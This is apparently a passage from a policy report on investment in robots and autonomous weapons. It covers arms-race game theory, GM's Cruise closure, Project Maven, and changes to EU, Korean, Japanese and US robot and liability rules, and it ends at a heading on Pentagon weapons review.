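This is a good reason to use robots, but not to remove the people watching them. General Motors (2024) reported that by the end of 2024, drivers were covering more than 10 million miles a month with Super Cruise. The system steers on suitable roads while the driver watches, so GM can learn from those miles with a person in every car.

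### Governments afraid of losing an industry

A company that fails at robots can invest in something else, but its country may lose suppliers and skills that took decades to build up. This happened to Japan's semiconductor industry, which made about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s and makes about a tenth today. South Korea's budget minister made a similar argument for his 5.1 trillion won plan, warning that the country could come to depend on foreign physical AI.

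Ministers who believe the next three years will decide everything have little reason to wait for better safety tests. South Korea's own history is the best argument against that belief. Samsung began making memory chips in 1983, more than a decade after its US competitors, and became the largest producer within about ten years. A late start can be expensive, but a company can still recover from it.

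### Jamming, speed and numbers

Armed forces have a stronger case for autonomy, at least for some weapons. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after the enemy jams its radio link. Russia and Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The operator sees the target until impact and can still turn the drone away. But the cables snag and limit the drone's range, so they don't help with strikes deep behind the front.

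Speed matters most when defending against an attack. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 67 seconds after it first becomes visible, 20 km away. At 900 metres a second, it takes 22 seconds. Since around 1980, warships have therefore carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. An attack on a parked fuel truck is seldom so urgent, and the commander can usually spare a minute for someone to look at the image of the target.

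Large numbers of cheap drones are harder to supervise closely. When Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in 2023, she said the US armed forces needed machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). If each drone needs its own pilot, a thousand drones need a thousand pilots, and South Korea and Japan already can't recruit enough soldiers. US officials told reporters that people would always be in control, but experts Bajak consulted expected faster computers and drone swarms to reduce people to supervisors.

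The US government most often names China as the reason for hurrying, as it did with Replicator. The United States declined to support a UN resolution, backed by 156 countries, on the dangers of an autonomous arms race. *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that the US cited the need to keep a technological lead over China and Russia. European governments mostly name Russia, and the threat they describe is easier to verify because Russian drones attack Ukraine every day.

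### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back on autonomous weapons or race to build them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives numbers for a similar choice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything the most competent people can. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

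| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Verification can change the result even if the numbers stay the same. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back for ten years, and that if one cheats, the other starts racing as soon as it finds out. Let *d* be the share of the ten years during which the cheat goes unnoticed, and treat the numbers as amounts per year. The cheat gets 4 until the other country notices and 2 afterwards:

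4*d* + 2(1 − *d*) = 2 + 2*d*

This is less than the 3 from honest restraint if *d* is below one half, so cheating would be worthwhile only if it stayed secret for more than five years. The calculation assumes that the victim can catch up. If a short lead is enough to win a war, even quick detection comes too late. Autonomy also depends largely on software, which inspectors can't count the way they count missiles.

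Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the first table overstates what a country gains by racing. A lead may not last, because rivals can steal or copy the technology, and haste makes disasters more likely. They lower the result of racing alone from 4 to 3 and that of a mutual race from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is only just true, because with their new numbers racing is still better if the other country races (1 instead of 0) and equally good if the other country holds back (3 either way). A cautious government would therefore still race.

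The result really changes if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, say 2 instead of 3. Each country then wants to do whatever the other does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better once *p* is above one half, so the countries need to trust each other, and inspections can provide that trust.

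*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and consider a catastrophe less bad than losing, both race. As their fear of catastrophe grows, each first becomes willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and eventually pauses whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other tries to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner widens the range of conditions in which states pause.

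*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race however large the shared catastrophe is. This could happen, for example, if the rival will go ahead anyway. Holding back then doesn't prevent the disaster, so its size no longer affects the decision.

Both models are about AI that could ruin everyone. A faulty drone usually harms far fewer people, so for most robots, fear of a shared disaster is a weaker reason for restraint. The main exception is an autonomous weapon whose mistake starts or widens a war.

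Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that can watch each other. In their model, a company gains from continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise profits by 2% and carries a 1% risk of ending the industry, the company continues. Once the monthly risk exceeds 2%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that the second will follow. Both may continue until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is probably reckless. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

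### Racing and safety

A country or company in a race also has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

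Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = μ / (*en*), or 1 if that is higher

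The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1. The last column uses the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for teams that all know one another's capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows the capabilities | Risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the risk here. Information about rivals' progress can also increase it, because the leading team takes more risks when it knows that another is close behind. Verifying that a rival has stopped still helps, but in practice inspectors may find it hard to do this without also learning how close the rival is to catching up.

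The model only partly fits robots. It assumes that there is one winner and that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whereas a robotaxi crash mainly hurts the company that owns the car. Companies therefore have more reason to be careful than the teams in the model. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that the teams choose their safety level only once, so none of them can slow down after seeing another do so.

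### Is the rival really racing?

Governments have raced to catch up with rivals that were actually behind them. In the 1960 US election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found no good public evidence that China was racing to build AGI. They add that a country that races because it expects its rival to race may persuade the rival to start.

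Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones. Much less is known about how independently China's weapons can operate, so a US official who cites the country's factories as proof that its weapons can choose their own targets is guessing.

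Many of those who warn about a race also have something to sell. Hyundai and Rainbow Robotics told South Korean lawmakers that Chinese companies could take over the market, and asked the state to buy robots. OpenAI has argued that some AI rules, such as limits on the use of copyrighted material, would reduce the United States' chances against China. The companies may be right, but officials should check such warnings with people who won't profit from the response.

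Unreliable weapons are also bad for the army that buys them. In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet, killing two allies, and a drone that misses its target wastes money and warns the enemy. Commanders therefore have reasons to want careful testing, even if they expect a war. Those reasons are weaker for very cheap weapons. If a drone costs a few hundred dollars and flies over enemy territory, its owner may accept many failures, and civilians there bear most of the risk.

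A lead in drones may not last long either. Russian engineers have examined the wreckage of the Hornet, and Ukrainian investigators recovered stored pictures from a Russian drone's computer. If each side can learn from the other's weapons within months, being first is less of an advantage than people who make the race argument assume.

### General Motors closes Cruise

Heavy investment doesn't make it impossible for a company to slow down. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, even though it had once planned on $50 billion of revenue from Cruise by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion from 2016 onwards and revenue of less than $500 million.

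In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money that expansion would take and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Competition led GM to give up, which can happen when one company is well ahead. Fudenberg and Koh mention earlier economic research on how competitors that fall behind become discouraged. The simple race game leaves out this possibility because neither player can quit.

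Investors didn't object. Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan wrote in a note, quoted by NBC Washington, that most had already stopped counting Cruise as part of GM's value. A high valuation pushes a company to expand only while investors believe the valuation.

Waymo kept growing after Cruise closed, but it was already expanding before then, so it may have reached its present size anyway. The change was probably an improvement for passengers, because a regulator had suspended Cruise, while Waymo, which came to dominate the market, has a good crash record.

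GM soon returned to autonomy. In June 2026 its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said that its personal cars would eventually be able to work as robotaxis too (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). GM plans to sell a system in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road on motorways, at first in an expensive electric Cadillac. In October 2026 it said it would extend the system to its large pickups and SUVs but gave no date.

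Profit is a large part of the reason. Carmakers earn about 10% on vehicles but can earn 30–40% on software services, according to PwC figures in Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). The same article cites an analyst who thinks GM will fall further behind Chinese carmakers and Tesla unless it can update its cars like computers. Some industry executives worry about safety and legal liability when control passes back and forth between car and driver. After leaving a business in which trained staff watched over the cars, GM is now developing one that relies on customers to take over.

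### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video using AI. It helps people choose what to attack, though it isn't a robot. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on it. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

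Other companies filled this gap. The data analysis company Palantir took over much of the work and in 2024 won a five-year contract to bring Maven to thousands of users at five US military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It had also replaced "six, eight, ten" other military systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A Pentagon memo from August directs another $244 million to Palantir through 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*).

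The protest drew public attention to a programme that few people had heard of, and it kept one of the world's best AI companies out of weapons work for several years. But the Pentagon still wanted Maven and had the money for it, so it only needed another supplier. It responded similarly in 2026, when it prepared to move its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies after a dispute over limits on military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

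Whoever controls the budget can slow a programme more effectively than a supplier can. In 2022 a Pentagon official blamed Congress for holding up a plan to divide Maven between agencies (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Congress has delayed far more drone purchases by withholding most of the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG than Google did by leaving, although members of Congress were mainly arguing about money.

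## Has the investment loosened the civil rules for robots?

The European Union loosened its rules for robots in 2026, partly because companies warned that they would otherwise invest elsewhere. The link is weaker in the other regions. South Korea and Japan chose light AI laws before they approved their largest robot budgets, and the United States has no general robot law to loosen. Some manufacturers want more rules, because customers hesitate to put a humanoid next to their workers without an agreed safety standard.

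### What EU law requires of a robot

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and one of these duties is human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much.

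The duty doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a person on the loop is enough. It also sets no limit on how many machines one person may watch. Oversight only has to be proportionate to the risk, the setting and the machine's autonomy.

AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent safety check, according to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A vision system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes close is a typical example.

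Robots in factories, warehouses and homes also have to meet the EU's machinery law. A new version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.
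- The maker must enable the machine to record the data behind its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- The machine must tell operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

The first rule will be hard to apply to a humanoid that takes open-ended instructions. It is also unclear whether a model that stopped learning before it was sold counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, a maker could avoid these rules by switching off learning, though the general safety rules would still apply.

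### How machines left the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. The AI part would delay the duties for high-risk systems. Its title did not mention the machinery law, and the idea of taking machines out of the AI Act's main regime came later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, calls it an amendment "presented at short notice" that remained contentious for a long time.

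Machine makers had asked for it. VDMA, the German machine makers' association, set out its demands in a position paper while the negotiations were still under way. Most of them resemble the final law:

| What VDMA wanted | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| Move machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where most duties come from product law | Moves it |
| Settle other overlaps through delegated acts, which governments can block more easily than implementing acts | Uses delegated acts |
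| Let makers rely on standards instead of an outside inspector where product law allows it | Confirms this in the introduction to the law |
| Not count parts that a product needs in order to work as safety components | Narrows the definition, but without this exception |
| Add no wording about changes to essential health and safety requirements | Orders the Commission to add AI requirements to them |

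The last two rows preserve some protection. Under the new definition, AI used only for convenience, quality control or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A model that controls a heavy humanoid as it folds shirts could therefore still be a safety component, since the robot might fall on someone if the model failed.

On 19 April 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised at the Hannover industrial fair to free industrial AI from what he called a "straitjacket". heise online's *Chancellor Merz* described this as meeting industry's demands. Four days later, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, against the wishes of the European Parliament. The member states and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May that exempted machinery. Germany had pushed hard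 for it, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

The European Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

### Is there a gap in protection until 2028?

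The AI Act's human oversight duty no longer applies directly to AI in machines. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendment, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, risk management, data and serious incident reporting. Parliament or the member states can block the Commission's text within two months of receiving it.

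*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, argues that this leaves workers facing two years of uncertainty. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

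The two-year figure overstates what workers lost. The AI Act's duties for AI inside products were due to start in August 2027, and the omnibus delayed them by a year for all products. They would not have applied to machines before August 2028 even if machines had stayed in the AI Act. The greater risk comes after that date, because the duties would have started automatically under the old arrangement but now depend on the Commission finishing its work and on nobody blocking it.

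The forklift driver might also have a record to use as evidence. If the brake counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require its safety data to be kept for a year. But the data are only meant to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the driver and the union would have to persuade an inspector to ask for them.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Raposo (2026), a critic of the AI Act who wanted deeper cuts, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus as a whole is "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. Her description fits the delay better than the machinery change, which altered who writes the rules.

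industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, sees a longer trend. It points out that lawmakers cut the categories of machine that need an outside safety check from 25 to six while negotiating the Machinery Regulation in 2023. Two of those six, however, are for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Lawmakers relaxed the checks on older kinds of machine and kept them for some of the newest.

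### Did investment cause the European change?

Europe's recent robot investments came too late to have caused the change. The Commission proposed the omnibus before it opened its 2026 robotics calls, and negotiators exempted machinery before the Commission announced the GRAIL robot model or Neura announced its $1.4 billion round.

Investment that companies had not yet made is a better explanation for the looser rules. At the Hannover fair, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said most of the company's 1 billion euro investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026) quotes him as saying he couldn't explain to shareholders "why I'm investing money in an environment where I'm being held back". He also called the Commission's original proposals too limited, and the final law went further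 on machinery than those proposals did.

Official documents partly confirm the motive. The law's introduction lists "competitiveness and innovation" as a reason for simplifying compliance, but its main reason for machinery is that two laws overlapped. A manufacturer could have had to show that the same anti-collision system met both. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that a typical small company will save up to 600,000 euros in the first year. This is an industry lobby's estimate of the maximum, so the usual saving is probably smaller.

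Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because medical device makers complained of it too and didn't get the same exemption. DIGITALEUROPE writes that the Commission had proposed in December to help them. The law firm Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* notes that the treatment of AI in surgical robots remains unresolved. One difference is that the German chancellor campaigned for the machine makers. Lawmakers may also have been more cautious about patients.

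The delay is better explained by late technical standards, which have little to do with investment. Companies were supposed to follow these standards, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Enforcing the duties on time would have left companies unsure how to comply.

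The exemption did not satisfy Busch. Five weeks after the law took effect, he was still arguing that regulation must not slow AI down, and said that a model could go through six or eight generations in the two years it takes to pass a law (trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026)). Governments that relax rules to attract investment seldom get a binding promise in return, and this exemption didn't require Siemens or anyone else to invest more in Europe.

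The omnibus also lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in machines and vehicles before the AI meets all the rules. A state that does so must first set detailed conditions and notify the Commission. The tests help companies gather evidence that a robot is safe, but they expose people to the robot before that evidence exists.

The United Kingdom, which is outside these rules, is a more direct example of a government changing its timetable for investment. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and buses from 2027 to spring 2026, and said the industry could create 38,000 jobs by 2035. Wayve had raised more than $1 billion the year before. The earlier date left the safety standard unchanged but gave officials less time to prepare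 the permits.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks, keep records and provide human supervision for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI in fields such as transport, health care and energy. The science ministry said around the launch that driverless vehicles were about the only existing products likely to qualify. A humanoid robot in a warehouse would usually fall outside the category, even if it were highly autonomous.

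The highest fine is 30 million won (about $21,400), less than a third of the price of a cheap Korean humanoid in 2025. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare, so the law works mainly as guidance until early 2027.

Workplace safety law matters more for most Korean robots. In November 2023 an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant crushed a man who was checking its sensor, apparently after misidentifying him as a box. Under a law from 2022, executives can go to prison when a worker dies because managers neglected safety. That gives companies a reason to supervise robots, but also to replace workers with them in dangerous jobs.

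South Korea began allowing robots on pavements in late 2023. Before then, the law treated delivery robots as vehicles, which barred them from pavements. A robot now needs a safety certificate, and its operator needs insurance. It can weigh up to 500 kg, and its speed limit depends on its weight, with a maximum of 15 km/h. The change also opened parks to more robots. A collision with a 500 kg robot would be serious even at walking speed, so the certificate matters for safety.

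Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months before the K-Humanoid Alliance started. Neither that law nor the pavement rules can be a result of the 2026 and 2027 budgets. An effect on the fines is harder to rule out, because the ministry settled on the grace period after the government had begun promoting humanoids. The ministry gave preparation as its reason, and the grace period applies to chatbots as much as to robots.

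The industry ministry's easing of the workplace rules for four-legged and humanoid robots, reported in October 2026, is more likely to have been influenced by investment. On 5 March the ministry invited Hyundai, Robros and others to a meeting that covered both support for companies and regulation. The agenda included training data, parts, field trials and better regulation for wider use of robots. Kim Sung-yeol, the official in charge, promised to expand research and trial support "significantly", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Explosive Growth in the Humanoid Market... MOTIE Reviews Strategies with Robot Companies*.

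That doesn't prove the companies got the rules they wanted in return for building robots. Older workplace rules were written for robots that stand behind a fence and make no sense for one that walks around a shipyard, so the ministry would have had to change them eventually. But it is worrying that the ministry promoting the robots is also deciding how to relax their rules.

### Japan

Japan's AI law passed in May 2025 and came fully into force that September. It sets up an AI policy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate harm and give guidance, but the law contains no fines and no special duties for robots. The government wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI, so attracting investment was part of the law's purpose. However, the law predates Takaichi's government, the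 10.5 trillion yen estimate and the award to Noetra.

Rules for particular machines are stricter. Since April 2023, Japan has allowed small delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h, less than half the top speed South Korea allows. The operator has to notify the local public safety commission, and the robot must have an emergency stop button. Driverless cars need a permit, and the company has to appoint someone to monitor them or respond when they need help. A METI working group has since looked at larger, faster delivery robots, which could carry more goods but would hurt people more in a collision.

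Japan had also relaxed its factory rules long before the present boom. For decades, employers had to fence off most powerful industrial robots. In December 2013 the labour ministry clarified that people and robots could share a space if the employer had assessed the risks and made the space safe. This helped manufacturers sell collaborative robot arms, but it also made safety depend less on a simple rule and more on each employer's judgement.

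The certification system that the government plans to link to its support for AI robots could instead tighten the rules. The government has not yet published the requirements, so nobody can tell how demanding they will be.

### The United States

No US federal law covers robots in general. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to robots and relies on general machine rules and an employer's duty to keep workers safe. Consumer product law covers household robots. For cars, the federal regulator NHTSA sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, while the states decide who may drive on their roads.

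In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A driverless car with a steering wheel and mirrors can meet the federal standards without the government first checking its driving software. A car designed without them needs an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year.

The Trump administration has made exemptions easier to get. In April 2025 it extended a programme for demonstration vehicles, which had covered only imports, to cars made in the United States. Zoox became the first company to benefit in August. In June 2025 the administration also promised to decide on applications for wider exemptions within months instead of years. Transport Secretary Sean Duffy justified the policy as part of a race with China. In early 2026 a House subcommittee was considering a bill to raise the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles.

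Lobbying against the US crash-reporting rule was only partly successful. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the rule, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Tesla disliked the rule, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's campaign. NHTSA kept the rule but narrowed it in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer had to report some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. The changes helped Tesla in particular because it had filed most of the driver-assistance reports.

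Researchers lost some data on assisted driving, but the main reports on fully driverless cars continued, so comparisons like the insurance institute's study of Waymo are still possible. Enforcement may have weakened more than the rules. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Musk's government efficiency team had dismissed about 30 of NHTSA's roughly 800 employees, including several from the small office that handles automated driving.

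Waymo and Tesla had raised or spent billions before these changes, so the money could have influenced them. But the election also came between the investment and the changes, and the new administration was loosening rules in many industries, including some that don't use robots. Musk's role is the best evidence of influence, and it came more from a political donation than from investment in cars.

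Attempts to override state AI laws have been less successful. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. It covered laws on "automated decision systems", which might have included state rules on driverless cars. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't cancel a state law by itself.

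Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in both Waymo and Anduril, helped launch a political fund in 2025 that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Most of the state laws in dispute concern chatbots, hiring or the largest AI models, so any loosening of the rules for robots would mostly be a side effect.

Some states have become stricter. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to a driverless car company when its car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they had nobody to ticket. Waymo and Zoox are based in California, so a concentration of robot companies doesn't always lead to weaker rules.

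### Did regions with less money change less?

Public robot budgets don't predict which region relaxed its law the most. The EU reserves far less public money for robots than South Korea or Japan, yet it made the largest change to a law that affects robots. It had more to relax because it had passed the most demanding AI law. Its weak market for industrial robots also made threats to invest elsewhere more frightening.

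Looser pavement rules are also hard to attribute to large investments, because a small company with a specific request and few opponents can change a law without billions of dollars. Virginia allowed delivery robots on pavements in 2017 after lobbying by Starship Technologies, a start-up that had just raised about $17 million. Other states followed, and Japan and South Korea opened their pavements to the robots in 2023.

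### When manufacturers want rules

Investors lose money when customers are afraid to use a robot. A recognised safety standard makes it easier for a factory owner to get insurance, satisfy inspectors and persuade workers to accept the robot. In Europe, a robot built to an official standard is also legally presumed to meet the law. This is why VDMA defended the Machinery Regulation while fighting the AI Act, and told lawmakers that the proper safety requirements were in the Regulation.

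In 2025 ISO published the first major revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The revision sets clearer requirements for safety functions and includes guidance on robots that share a space with people. But humanoids carry a risk of falling because they have to balance, unlike most industrial robots, which are bolted down.

Cutting the power stops a robot arm safely, but it can make a humanoid fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The Machinery Regulation normally requires the power to the motors to be cut after a stop, but it allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors that it remains still. It also requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks. A humanoid maker therefore has to work out how the robot can crouch, hold still or put down a load before switching off, and how to prove that this works.

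Engineers from companies including Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics are helping to write an ISO standard for robots that must actively balance to stay upright. So far, Agility's customers have mostly kept people out of the areas where its robot Digit works. A standard that let people and humanoids work side by side would open a much larger market, so the companies have a strong reason to finish it. They also have a reason to keep the tests affordable. Companies provide many of the experts on standards committees, and industriAll Europe expects these committees to make many of the decisive choices about AI in machinery.

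Ståhl and Romani add that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". A company can choose a different way to comply, and an inspector can only enforce what the law requires.

### Who pays when a robot hurts someone?

Liability law can make safety profitable without specifying how a company must build its robots. Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots in use, and they injure one person a year at a cost of 500,000 euros. Fitting the whole fleet with a better sensor would cost 150,000 euros a year and halve the injuries.

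| Share of cases victims win | Maker's expected payments a year | Saved by the sensor | Worth buying for the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 euros | 50,000 euros | No |
| 80% | 400,000 euros | 200,000 euros | Yes |

The sensor prevents 250,000 euros of harm a year in both cases, so it is worth its price to society. But the maker buys it only if victims have a good chance of winning their claims, and winning is difficult when the evidence is inside a neural network that even the maker can't fully explain.

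The EU has made such cases easier to win. Its new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers defects from updates or learning after the sale, if the maker still controls them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a robot was defective if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

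The EU adopted this directive in 2024 and did not weaken it in the omnibus. It dropped a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who had to prove that someone was at fault. The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology companies had opposed the proposal. Axel Voss, who led work on it in the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

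Since 2018, South Korea's product liability law has allowed courts to presume a defect in some cases, and to award up to three times the damage if a company knew of a serious danger and did nothing. Japan's 1994 law covers physical products. A victim can therefore sue the maker of a robot with faulty software, but may need another legal basis to sue a company that supplied only the software. This limit could matter if many manufacturers build robots on Noetra's model.

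In the United States, courts fill some of the gaps that Congress has left in the rules for robots. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman while the driver was using Tesla's driver-assistance system. The driver admitted that he had taken his eyes off the road, but the jury still found Tesla a third responsible. A company deciding how many people should watch its robots has to consider the risk of such a verdict, even where no regulator has set a number.

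## Who limits military autonomy inside each country?

In the United States, the military mostly limits itself. Its rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change without Congress's approval. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days. Senators have tried to write the current rules into law. The AI company Anthropic lost its Pentagon work after refusing to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. European and Japanese limits have held up better as spending has grown, although they leave large gaps.

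### Three signatures, twice

If a company offers the Pentagon a loitering munition that can search an area for fuel trucks and attack them by itself, the programme's managers first check whether Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies. The directive covers armed systems, including guided munitions that select targets automatically, but not cyber weapons, mines, unarmed robots or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

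The managers then have to record whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. Four kinds are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against objects such as missiles, when an attack is very fast or very large
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
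- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The truck hunter fits none of these, because it attacks instead of defending and its operator chooses only a type of target. It therefore needs three senior officials' approval at two points:

| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
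| Before troops receive it | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

Testers also have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers have to check that it complies with the law of war. The process starts again if the algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings change so much that the original approval no longer covers them.

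The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Human Rights Watch counts this waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. In a war, almost any weapon could seem urgent. The president appoints all of these officials with the Senate's consent, but nobody outside the Pentagon has to approve an individual weapon.

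### How weapons avoid the review

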